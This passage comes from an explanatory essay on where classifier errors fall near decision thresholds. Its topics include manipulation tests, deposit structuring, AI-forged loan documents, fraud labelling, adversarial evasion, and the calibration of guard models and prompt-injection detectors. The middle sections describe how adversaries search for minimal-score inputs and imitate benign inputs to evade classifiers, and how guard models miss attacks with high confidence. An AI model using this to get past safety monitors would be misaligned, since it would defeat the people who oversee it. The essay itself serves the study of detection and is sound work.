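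Suppose 3% of people score in the last one-point band below a cut-off and 2% in the first band above it, and the smoothed lines reach those same heights at the cut-off. The log difference between the heights is ln(2/3), or about −0.41. If its standard error is 0.05, it is about eight standard errors from zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. A distribution that simply slopes downwards doesn't produce such a result, because its two lines meet at the cut-off.

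McCrary applied the test to elections to the US House of Representatives, where no candidate can control the exact result, and found no jump at 50% of the vote. But McCrary found strong evidence of manipulation in votes on bills within the House, where members can make deals and check that others kept them.

The test can miss manipulation that moves people across the threshold in both directions. McCrary imagines teachers marking an exam that decides who must attend summer school. They fail some students who barely passed and would benefit from the classes, and pass an equal number who barely failed and would not. The changes cancel out, so the test does not detect them. The 45,000 Colombians who scored 31 would affect a test at 47 only if their true scores were close to 47, where their removal would leave a gap.

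A positive result also doesn't identify the manipulated cases. If 3,000 people score just below a cut-off where we would expect 2,500, about 500 have probably moved there, but their scores look the same as those of the 2,500 who belong there.

### Cash deposits below a reporting limit

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the government, which uses the reports to detect money laundering and other crimes. A drug dealer with $27,000 could try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money was earned legally. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to prove that the money came from drugs without the report that might have led them to investigate.

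A deposit of $9,000 can be legal. To convict someone of structuring, the government must prove that the person structured transactions, knew about the banks' duty to report, and intended to evade it, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by TIGTA, the inspector general for the US tax authority. In 1994, the Supreme Court ruled that the government also had to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal. Congress responded by removing the word "willfully" from the law, which ended that requirement.

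A deposit record doesn't show intent. A restaurant that takes in $3,000 a day in cash and goes to the bank every three days also deposits about $9,000 each time. To a bank that sees only the amounts and dates, the restaurant and the drug dealer can look identical, so this is a case of class overlap.

TIGTA examined a random sample of investigations in which the tax authority had seized money, mainly for structuring, between 2012 and 2014. It could determine the source of the money in 278 of them, and in 252 of those (91%) the money was legal. Of these 252 cases, 210 involved businesses, mostly ones that handle cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. Investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of transactions and had usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money. In 54 cases, the owner gave a realistic explanation or defence, but in 43 of these TIGTA found no evidence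 that investigators had considered it.

Some of the 252 owners may have broken the law, since splitting deposits to avoid a report is illegal even when the money was legally earned. But the seizure programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises. By that standard, only 26 of the 278 cases were correct, or 47 including those where investigators found a tax violation. The error rate depends on whether "harmful" means evading a report or hiding another crime. We can't use TIGTA's sample to estimate what share of all deposits just under $10,000 are criminal, because it includes only cases that investigators chose to pursue.

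In October 2014, the tax authority announced that it would stop seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015.

FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau in charge of suspicious activity reports, stated jointly with bank regulators that deposits near $10,000 do not require a report unless the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, Treasury Under Secretary Hurley called the effort spent on such reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

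According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), the Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer. This could help distinguish an established restaurant from a new customer with unexplained cash. A higher threshold would also be a natural test of whether people adapt to the limit. If it rose to $20,000, people who split deposits to avoid reports would have reason to deposit more at a time, while the restaurant would probably still deposit about $9,000.

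### Documents altered or generated with AI

Lenders, insurers and employers often rely on documents to decide whether to pay. AI tools now make it easier to alter a bank statement or generate a receipt. These documents have no published passing score, so researchers can't count how many bunch near a threshold and have to test what checkers notice.

In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents change the names, addresses and account numbers in 47 genuine financial documents. The agents produced 134 forged files for three fictitious loan applicants, keeping the original layouts, amounts and dates. Three people with experience reviewing loan applications each checked one applicant's files without knowing they were forged.

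The reviewers returned 132 judgements: 115 "clear", 15 "suspicious" and 2 "insufficient information". Their reasons pointed to an actual edit in only 14 cases, and all 14 depended on account or tax numbers that didn't match. The editing process had introduced these mismatches, and the researchers had knowingly left them in.

| Contradiction in the numbers | Files reviewed | Reviewer noticed |
|---|---|---|
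| Within the file | 23 | 9 |
| Only with another of the applicant's files | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

The 31 files without a contradiction may have been impossible to recognise as fake from the documents alone, so a lender would have to check with the bank or employer that issued them. The other 101 contained a contradiction, but the reviewers missed it in 87. They rarely expressed doubt, so rechecking only the uncertain judgements would have missed most of these errors. When reviewers criticised a file's appearance, the features they cited were also in the genuine document.

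The study is small, and its researchers list an affiliation with Scam.ai, a company that sells fraud detection. The reviewers were freelancers who earned $25 or $30 for checking more than 40 files each, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Because every file was forged, the results don't show how often the reviewers would have rejected a genuine one.

False positives can be common too. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, found that people wrongly called real receipts and lists synthetic in 51.3% of cases. They often cited creases, warped paper or misaligned text, which are normal on thermal-paper receipts. Telling staff to look harder for visual flaws could therefore make them reject more honest expense claims. The paper instead recommends training people to distinguish ordinary imperfections from signs of AI generation.

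AI-generated documents are also hard for software to detect. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested existing detectors of AI-generated images on documents such as invoices and medical records. The detectors' average AUROC was more than 7% lower than on ordinary pictures. Training on documents recovered only part of the loss.

### Missing and late outcomes

Counts of fraud are least reliable near the threshold. When a card company declines a genuine purchase, the customer may pay with another card, and the company may never learn of its mistake. If it approves a fraudulent purchase, the cardholder will probably complain. The company therefore hears about many of its false negatives but few of its false positives.

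The classifier's decisions also affect the data used to train its successor. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) explains that investigators check transactions that trigger alerts and label them as fraudulent or genuine. The quickest feedback therefore comes from transactions the classifier has already flagged.

For other transactions, the label usually depends on a chargeback, a cardholder's request to get the money back. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) reports that the chargeback typically arrives nearly a month after the purchase. Some cardholders never notice a fraud, and others request a chargeback for a different reason, such as faulty goods. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) warns that incomplete labels can give a misleading picture of recent decisions.

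Suppose a card company declines purchases that score 50 or more, and fraudsters have just learned to keep their scores below that. Last week, 60 of the 1,000 purchases that scored between 45 and 50 were fraudulent, but only 15 of the victims have complained, so the company sees a fraud rate of 1.5% instead of 6%. It also declined 300 purchases that scored between 50 and 55. The company assumes half of these were fraudulent, because an investigation last year found that rate, but nearly all are genuine now that the fraudsters have moved to lower scores. The company therefore underestimates both its false negatives and its false positives, and overestimates how well the threshold works.

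*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that a company can't guarantee its current error rate from its existing data alone, however it analyses that data. Before any labels arrive for this week's approved purchases, the company's records are consistent with all of them being genuine and with all of them being fraudulent. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how quickly fraud changes.

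Deng's remedy is to audit a random sample of transactions, including ones that the system would approve or block automatically. The company then adds an allowance for changes since the audits and automates a decision only if

$$\text{highest plausible error rate in the audits} + \text{allowed change per week} \times \text{average age in weeks} \leq \text{limit}$$

Suppose the limit is 1%, and the error rate in audits that are four weeks old on average was at most 0.6%. If the company allows for a rise of 0.05 percentage points a week, the total is 0.8%, and the company can automate the decision. If it allows for 0.15 points a week, the total is 1.2%, and the cases go to human reviewers.

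Deng tested the method with simulated audits on three financial-crime datasets, without allowing for change. The method automated 67% to 84% of decisions, while reviews and audits together covered 24% to 46% of cases. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually increased the reviewers' workload.

A test for bunching doesn't need fraud labels, so a company that records its declined transactions can run one immediately. Weeks before complaints arrive, a sudden excess of purchases just below the threshold could reveal that fraudsters have adapted. The excess would probably be less sharp than in Colombia, because fraudsters seldom know the exact threshold or how a purchase will score.

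## Errors made with high confidence

Some adversaries go well past the threshold. One Colombian municipality recorded 45,000 scores of 31 when 47 would have been enough. Such manipulation produces confident errors, which are wrong decisions based on scores far from the threshold.

High-confidence errors are the main objection to the idea that errors concentrate among ambiguous inputs. If a classifier labels an input harmless with high confidence, and any person could see that it is harmful, the error has nothing to do with ambiguity.

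### What an adversary may aim for

An adversary may look for the smallest change that gets an input through, as in the models of least-cost evasion by Dalvi, Hardt and their colleagues. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, argue that this is a poor strategy, because a slight change in the threshold will block the input again. In this work, first presented in 2013, they recommend aiming for the lowest score attainable without changing the input too much. The two aims swap the goal and the constraint:

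$$\text{smallest change:}\quad \min_x\, d(x,x_0)\ \text{ subject to }\ g(x)<t$$

$$\text{lowest score:}\quad \min_x\, g(x)\ \text{ subject to }\ d(x,x_0)\le d_{\max}$$

Here *x*₀ is the original input, *g* is the score, *t* is the threshold, and *d* is the distance between the original and the altered version.

Which aim makes sense depends on how much effort further changes take. In the earlier filter example, getting through was worth 20 units of effort and each point took 1. Lowering an input's score from 55 to just under 50 takes about 5 units, and lowering it to just under 40 takes about 15. The extra 10 units protect against a drop in the threshold to 40, and they are worthwhile only if the sender thinks that drop is more likely than not. If software makes each point almost effortless, aiming for the lower score is nearly always worthwhile.

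An adversary may also try an input unlike anything in the training data. Training fits a classifier's scores to the examples it has but does little to constrain its scores on other inputs. An unfamiliar input may therefore get any score, from very low to very high. Biggio and colleagues point out that the adversary can't be confident such an input will pass.

### Why a classifier can be sure and wrong

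Biggio and colleagues first tried their method on a program that recognized handwritten digits. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the program reliably classified an altered image as a 7 although people could plainly see a 3. Around the same time, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too faint for people to notice could make neural networks mislabel photographs. In the best-known case, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, a network was 58% confident that a photograph showed a panda. After the researchers added faint noise, the network was 99% confident that it showed a gibbon. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples.

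Classifiers make errors with high confidence partly because they add up many small pieces of evidence. Suppose a classifier assigns a 99% probability that a 10,000-pixel image shows a 3 rather than a 7. The odds are 99 to 1, and their natural logarithm is about 4.6. If an invisible change to each pixel lowers the log odds by 0.001, all the changes together lower them by 10, to −5.4. The classifier then assigns a probability of more than 99% to the 7. Changing about 4,600 pixels would have been enough to reach the decision threshold, but the adversary has no reason to stop there when the remaining changes are just as hard to see.

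High-confidence errors can also occur because a score usually compares the classes without measuring whether the input resembles any of them. A program trained only on 3s and 7s still has to score a photograph of a shoe, and nothing in its training ensures that the score will be close to the middle.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Confidence here means the probability that a classifier gives to the label it chose, so with two labels it runs from 50% to 100%. To calculate the ECE, researchers sort the decisions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its decisions that are right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more decisions:

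$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

*N* is the number of decisions, and |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*.

Suppose a guard model makes 80 decisions with 95% confidence and gets 68 (85%) right, then makes another 20 with 70% confidence and gets 14 (70%) right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points in the first group and matches it in the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by group size, is 8%. Yet the model made 12 of its 18 errors with 95% confidence.

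The ECE is even less informative when harmful inputs are rare. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier missed five harmful ones. Even if it was certain that all five were harmless, they would add at most 0.0005 percentage points to the ECE. Biswas (2026) proves this limit in *Confidently Wrong* and describes a real detector of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI model reads. Its ECE was 6.2% on all 838 inputs, but 90.7% on the 60 attacks among them.

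The detector behind the 90.7% figure still caught 78% of the attacks, because its threshold was only 0.004. Biswas also reports that three detectors averaged at least 99% confidence that the attacks they missed were harmless, but their thresholds ran from 0.004 to 0.028, so any miss had to have a confidence above 97%. With a threshold of 0.004, a score of 0.003 can be a near miss even though it reads as 99.7% confidence that the input is harmless. A study of confident errors therefore needs to consider how the scores are distributed as well as their face value.

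### How often guard models are sure and wrong

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Even the best-calibrated models had an average expected calibration error of 14.4% on users' requests and 11.4% on AI models' answers. On one set of requests, three of the models (Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard) made most of their decisions with 90% to 100% confidence.

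On adversarial requests, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. That F1 implies that at most about 13% of its decisions were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong decisions. Most of the ECE must therefore have another cause, such as correct decisions made with too little confidence.

Llama Guard's ECE of 69.3% and Llama Guard 2's 59.6% on the same requests are better evidence of confident errors. A model that chooses between two labels is always at least 50% confident in its choice, so underconfidence alone can't push the ECE above 50%.

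A small test by Liu and colleagues suggests one reason for such errors. They gave the guard models only the word "unsafe", which a person would not read as a request. Llama Guard rated this input 82% likely to be unsafe, and one version of Aegis Guard rated it about 90% likely.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured confident errors as the share of test inputs that a guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard made substantially more of these errors than their own model, LLaDA-Guard, although Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, 10.9% for WildGuard and 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard.

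Most guard models read a text and predict its label. LLaDA-Guard instead hides some of the words and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. Its score is the difference between the two results. Because the score draws on words throughout the text, a single alarming phrase should have less influence. When Lek and colleagues revealed requests to other guard models a little at a time, the scores often jumped to near certainty as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared.

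Their results also show that two models with the same ECE can make very different errors. Log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong answer adds 2.3 at 90% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE (12.7% and 12.6%), but their average log losses were 1.69 and 0.50, so Llama Guard 4 must have made some of its errors with extreme confidence.

### Where the errors fall in ordinary tests

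Confident errors are common, but they aren't always the majority. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave six general-purpose language models about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half harmful and half benign. All six were overconfident. Hu then measured each model's error rate on the half of the items where it was most confident. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, did the same with ResponseGuard, a model that screens AI answers. From these error rates we can calculate the share of each model's errors that fell in its more confident half, which would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to accuracy.

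| Model | Error rate, all items | Error rate, more confident half | Share of errors in that half |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResponseGuard | 17.2% | 5.5% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 38% |

Most errors therefore fell where the models were less confident. But the benchmarks were fixed sets of examples, and nobody was adapting inputs to these models. Also, if a model is overconfident, the "less confident" half of its decisions may include many with a stated confidence above 90%.

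Some errors in Hu's tests were on inputs that few people would find difficult. Llama-3.1-8B flagged a harmless sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B allowed a slur-free statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. Each error was typical of its model, as Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones.

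Developers can reduce overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log odds by a fixed number. The best number ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Dividing by 2.7 turns a stated confidence of 99% into about 85%, and dividing by 9.0 turns it into about 62%. Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It didn't change any decision or the order of the items by confidence, so a harmful input that ranked among the safest-looking ones before the correction still ranks there afterwards.

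The correction also depends on data that resemble the inputs the model will receive. Liu and colleagues chose their scaling factor using ordinary requests, and when they applied it to adversarial ones, Llama Guard's ECE fell only from 69.3% to 65.6%.

### Guard models that reason first

Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Na examined one with 3 billion parameters and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. Nearly all its errors must therefore be made with high confidence, including any on inputs that people would find ambiguous. This means we can learn almost nothing about such a model's mistakes from how far its scores are from the threshold.

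Scores like these also make the threshold hard to adjust. If harmful inputs and wrongly flagged benign ones all score 1, raising the threshold can't separate them. When Na allowed the model to flag only 1% of benign inputs, the model kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) traces how this certainty develops by interrupting a model's reasoning after each token and checking the probability of a positive verdict, such as "unsafe". On inputs that the model wrongly flagged, the probability rose steadily until it was close to certainty. The final score therefore probably reflects how well the verdict fits the preceding reasoning, even when that reasoning contains a mistake. Repeating the reasoning seldom exposes doubt either. When Na did so, only 2.5% of the verdicts on text changed.

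### Detecting adversarial inputs

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that recognising and rejecting manipulated inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

Suppose a spam filter can label a message as spam or legitimate, or reject it as manipulated. It labels every original message correctly. If someone changes up to ten words, it either still gives the right label or rejects the message. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes to five words:

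1. Run the detector on the altered message. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the message, search all the messages that differ from it by up to five words. Find one that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives.

The search always succeeds, because the original message is at most five words from the altered version and the detector accepts it. Any other message the search finds is also within five words of the altered version, so it is at most ten from the original. The detector never gives a wrong label within that range.

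A detector can be converted into a classifier, but the classifier withstands only half as much change to its input and can take an impossible amount of computing to run. For a message of 100 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, there are more than 10²⁷ messages to search. A practical detector could therefore exist even if no practical classifier of equal strength did. But the conversion needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A claim to have built a very strong detector should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to have built the corresponding classifier.

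Tramèr used this argument to check 14 published detectors of manipulated images. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any then known. Many of these detectors later failed completely in tests.

The theorem covers only changes within a set distance of an original input, so it doesn't apply to a spammer who writes a new message. It also assumes that the detector uses only the input. A bank that calls a customer about a suspicious transfer gets information that such a detector lacks.

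### When an adversary also has to convince people

The digit and panda images had to fool only a program. A phishing email also has to convince its recipient, and a forged bank statement may have to get past a loan officer. An input that scores very low but looks absurd to people is useless to these adversaries, so they have to keep their inputs plausible whatever the classifier's weaknesses are.

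The harmful content also has to keep working. Biggio and colleagues note that a spammer can change only so many words before a message loses its meaning. In a malicious PDF file, an attacker can add material but can't feasibly remove any. These constraints limit how far an adversary can lower the score, and they rule out many of the unfamiliar inputs on which the score is unreliable.

Even when no human will check the input, an attacker can have a better chance of success by imitating legitimate inputs. Because scores are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, Biggio and colleagues added a term to their search that favours inputs resembling known legitimate ones. The attack may then need to change the input more, but it is more likely to succeed. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report*, attacks on neural networks that screened PDF files had little success without imitation but were highly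 successful when the attacker used it and had full knowledge of the network.

However, content can stay usable without becoming plausible. Someone who sends a threat, for example, wants the victim to recognise it. An adversary needs plausibility only to deceive the recipient or satisfy a human reviewer. Reviewers create that need only for inputs they might see, so if cases go to people only when the classifier is unsure, inputs with very low scores don't have to look plausible to a reviewer.

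An adversary may imitate legitimate inputs so well that a harmful input is plausible but not ambiguous. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 identical messages, one of which is harmful. If it gives each message a 0.001 probability of being harmful, its scores are perfectly calibrated, and a well-informed person would also confidently call each message benign. The classifier's error on the harmful message is therefore a confident one, and neither better calibration nor a careful reader could prevent it.

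### When errors should gather in the ambiguous region

Whether the claim holds depends on what the adversary can change, who else judges the input, and how closely the classifier's score follows human judgement.

| | Errors should gather among ambiguous inputs if | They should fall elsewhere if |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of changes | Each further change takes effort or weakens the harmful content | Further changes are almost free, or the adversary expects the threshold to move |
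| The classifier's score | It roughly follows a well-informed person's judgement | It depends on cues that people ignore, or the input is unlike the training data |
| Other judges | The input also has to get past a person who would object to obvious harm | Only a program has to accept the input, or the recipient is meant to recognise the harm |
| Resemblance to benign inputs | The harmful purpose leaves some trace, but benign inputs leave similar traces | No benign input looks similar, or the imitation is complete |

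A fake invoice sent to a finance director meets most of the conditions for ambiguity, because the sender has to ask for money, honest suppliers ask for money too, and the director will ignore anything absurd. If a filter misses a misspelled insult on a forum, which meets few of those conditions, the error will probably be obvious to every reader.

Requests to AI models fall between these cases. A dual-use request can serve either a harmful or a legitimate purpose, and someone who wants a particular answer still has to ask for something close to it. But a program receives the request first, so the request only has to look plausible to a person if someone reviews it. The guard models that screen these requests also often give wrong classifications with high confidence. The harmful requests they miss will therefore include some that are ambiguous and some that a person would have recognised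 at once.

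## What content moderation data show

Unlike spammers and fraudsters, who want something the rules forbid, many people on social media only want attention, but that also gives them a reason to come close to breaking the rules. In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters on a call that people engage more with posts that come closer to what the rules prohibit, and that this seemed to be true wherever the company drew the line (transcript in Facebook 2018). The blog Fulcra quotes a note in which Zuckerberg added that people engage more with such posts "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

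### Borderline posts and reach

Suppose a platform removes posts that score 90 or more. A post that scores 50 gets 1,500 views, and each further point brings 10 more. A comedian who means no harm but wants the largest possible audience will aim for 89 and get 1,890 views. If many people do this, posts bunch just below the threshold. Because classifiers' scores are imprecise, more acceptable posts will then be removed and more violating posts will stay up, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

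If the platform lowered the threshold to 80, the comedian would just move to 79. Zuckerberg's remedy was demotion, which means showing borderline posts to fewer people. Cutting the reach of a post that scores 89 by about a fifth would bring it back to 1,500 views. If the platform cut reach at every score above 50 by enough to cancel the extra views, the comedian would gain nothing by moving closer to the threshold. A sudden cut at 70 would work less well, because the comedian could aim for 69.

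The claim about engagement rests on Facebook's own research. Outsiders can count likes and comments, but they seldom know how close a post came to breaking the platform's rules. Independent researchers have since studied which harmful posts the social network Bluesky misses (described below), but they didn't measure engagement, so their results can't confirm or refute the claim.

### Meta's mistaken removals

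In January 2025, Zuckerberg said that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). Meta decided to keep searching for illegal content and severe violations, but to rely more on users' reports for less severe ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and an estimated 10% to 20% of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks.

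Meta's removals for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that weekly moderation mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% by that quarter.

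A fall in the number of mistakes can exaggerate the gain in accuracy. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 160 of them wrongly, and later removes 400, 40 of them wrongly, its mistakes fall by 75%, but the share of removals that are wrong falls only from 16% to 10%.

Meta now publishes its precision, the percentage of removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff label a sample of removed content, and if two reviewers disagree about an item, a third person decides. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision for that quarter at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, puts wrong removals at more than 36.5 million and 16.2 million, respectively. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community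 Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures suggest an improvement since December 2024, but the estimate from then may have covered a different mix of removals.

Precision also leaves out the harmful posts that Meta misses. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent content and harassment became more common on Facebook after the change. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation, objects that Meta had also changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech. A post that counted as a violation in 2024 might not count in 2025, so a stable rate of violations could hide an increase in posts that the old rules prohibited.

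None of these figures measures how close the misjudged content was to the policy line. A wrongly removed holiday photo counts the same as a wrongly removed joke about religion. At least some mistakes were not caused by ambiguity. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a software bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

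The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish moderation data. It also lets users challenge decisions, first through the platform's complaint system and then through independent bodies. The resulting figures differ greatly, even for one company.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Facebook removals worldwide that were wrong, from a labelled sample (mid-2026) | about 9% |
| Automated actions on Facebook and Instagram in the EU that Meta later reversed (first half of 2025) | 4.1% |
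| Complaints about removed Facebook posts that led Meta to restore them (first half of 2025) | 35% |
| Automated removals by TikTok in the EU not confirmed as accurate (second half of 2025) | 2.4% |
| Videos removed by TikTok worldwide and later reinstated (last quarter of 2025) | 4.8% |
| Appealed decisions in the EU that platforms reversed (first two years of the law) | 30% |

The second and third rows come from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The TikTok figures come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The last row covers 165 million appealed decisions and comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

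A single set of errors could produce all three of Meta's figures. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. Of the 90 people whose posts were wrongly removed, 40 complain, and so do 80 people whose posts did break the rules. The platform restores only the posts of those 40. Then 9% of all removals were wrong, the platform reversed 4% of all removals, and 33% of complaints succeeded. The reversal rate is lower than the error rate because 50 people with good grounds never complained.

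Meta acknowledges that its reversal rate is only a rough guide, since some errors are never reversed and some reversals don't correct an error. Its rates for Facebook posts in each EU language range from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 18.5% in German, all higher than the overall 4.1%. The overall figure probably also includes accounts. Facebook closed 109 million accounts in those six months, nearly all automatically, and restored fewer than 1% after complaints. If accounts are included, the many obvious fakes make the automated systems look more accurate than they are on ordinary posts.

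The meaning of TikTok's 2.4% depends on how TikTok defines "confirmed as accurate". If auditors checked a random sample, the figure resembles Meta's precision. If TikTok counted every decision it didn't later reverse, the figure leaves out errors that nobody contested.

Platforms now use a common reporting template, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* describes as a way to compare the volume of decisions. Kieran Maynard, who combined the reports of 33 services for the second half of 2025, notes that the template also includes accuracy, precision and recall (the share of harmful content that a system catches). But platforms measure themselves against different rules. In the first half of 2025, they made 99% of their decisions under their own terms and conditions, according to the Commission. A platform that bans all nudity may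 report fewer errors than one that makes exceptions for art, because its rule is easier to apply.

### Complaints by type of content

Facebook's complaint data provide a rough test of whether errors gather near the policy line. Meta demotes posts that it considers problematic but doesn't remove, so demoted posts should on average be closer to the line than removed ones. If errors concentrate there, complaints about demotions should succeed more often than complaints about removals. The percentages below are calculated from Meta's counts for the EU in the first half of 2025.

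| Type of content | Share of removals that were automated | Successful complaints about removals | Successful complaints about demotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity | 94% | 55% | 56% |
| Sexual solicitation | 78% | 58% | 56% |
| Suicide and self-injury | 68% | 27% | 69% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% | 46% |
| Violent and graphic content | 44% | 22% | 59% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 45% |
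| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% | 60% |

In five of the seven categories, complaints about demotions succeeded at least two and a half times as often as complaints about removals. This fits the claim, but it could also be because software made almost all the demotions, while people made many of the removals. When software made the decision, a person may first look at the post after a complaint, and can then correct obvious mistakes as well as borderline ones. For nudity and sexual solicitation, where software also made most of the removals, the two success rates are almost equal. For suicide and self-injury, however, software made 68% of the removals and the gap is still large.

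The low success rate for hateful conduct doesn't show that the removed posts were clear violations either. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoPE* that platforms write rules for frontline reviewers that leave little room for judgement. Two reviewers who follow the same rules may agree about a post that the public would find ambiguous.

The data are less informative about false negatives, because nobody complains about a harmful post that only willing readers saw. Users complained 1.9 million times that Meta had left up a Facebook post they had reported, and Meta removed the post in about 10% of cases.

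### Why appeals are a biased sample

People are more likely to contest a decision if they think they might win. Suppose a platform removes 900 posts that clearly break its rules and 100 that are close calls. If users complain about 5% of the first group and 50% of the second, the platform will receive 45 complaints about clear violations and 50 about close calls. Close calls would then make up 10% of removals but 53% of complaints. A researcher who read only the complaints would greatly overestimate the share of removals that were close calls.

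The law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein analysed a similar problem in 1984. They asked which legal disputes go to trial, given that both sides can save money by settling. Each side estimates the chance that the plaintiff (the person who sues) will win, and they can't agree on a settlement if

$$(P_{\text{plaintiff}} - P_{\text{defendant}}) \times \text{amount at stake} > \text{extra cost of a trial}$$

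If $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 more than a settlement, they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's. When the evidence is overwhelming, both sides agree that the plaintiff's chance of winning is near 0% or near 100%, so their estimates can't differ by that much. Most disputes that reach trial are therefore close to the legal standard. As the two sides' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' share of wins at trial approaches 50%, even if plaintiffs would win 90% of all disputes.

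One European figure looks like a confirmation. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed, the European Commission reports. But the match may be a coincidence, because the model's assumptions fit these disputes poorly:

- **Unequal stakes.** The 50% result requires both sides to have about as much to gain or lose. A shop that depends on its Facebook page has far more at stake than Meta does.
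- **Cheap complaints.** A trial is expensive, while a complaint to a platform takes a few clicks, so people have less reason to drop a hopeless one.
- **No bargaining.** A platform usually either restores a post or doesn't. It has no need to negotiate with the author.
- **Wins by default.** Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body that hears disputes about six platforms, including content they left up. In its first months, more than three-quarters of its decisions went against the platforms, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Some of those decisions went to the user only because the platform never sent the content.

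Economists have also shown that almost any win rate is possible when one side knows more than the other about the strength of a case.

The weaker idea, that people contest close calls more often, still fits Facebook's figures. Users contested 23% of removals for bullying and 21% for hateful conduct, but only 4% for spam. Adversaries make this difference hard to interpret, because a spammer can publish another post faster than they can file a complaint, and so may not contest even a mistaken removal.

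### Coded and reclaimed language

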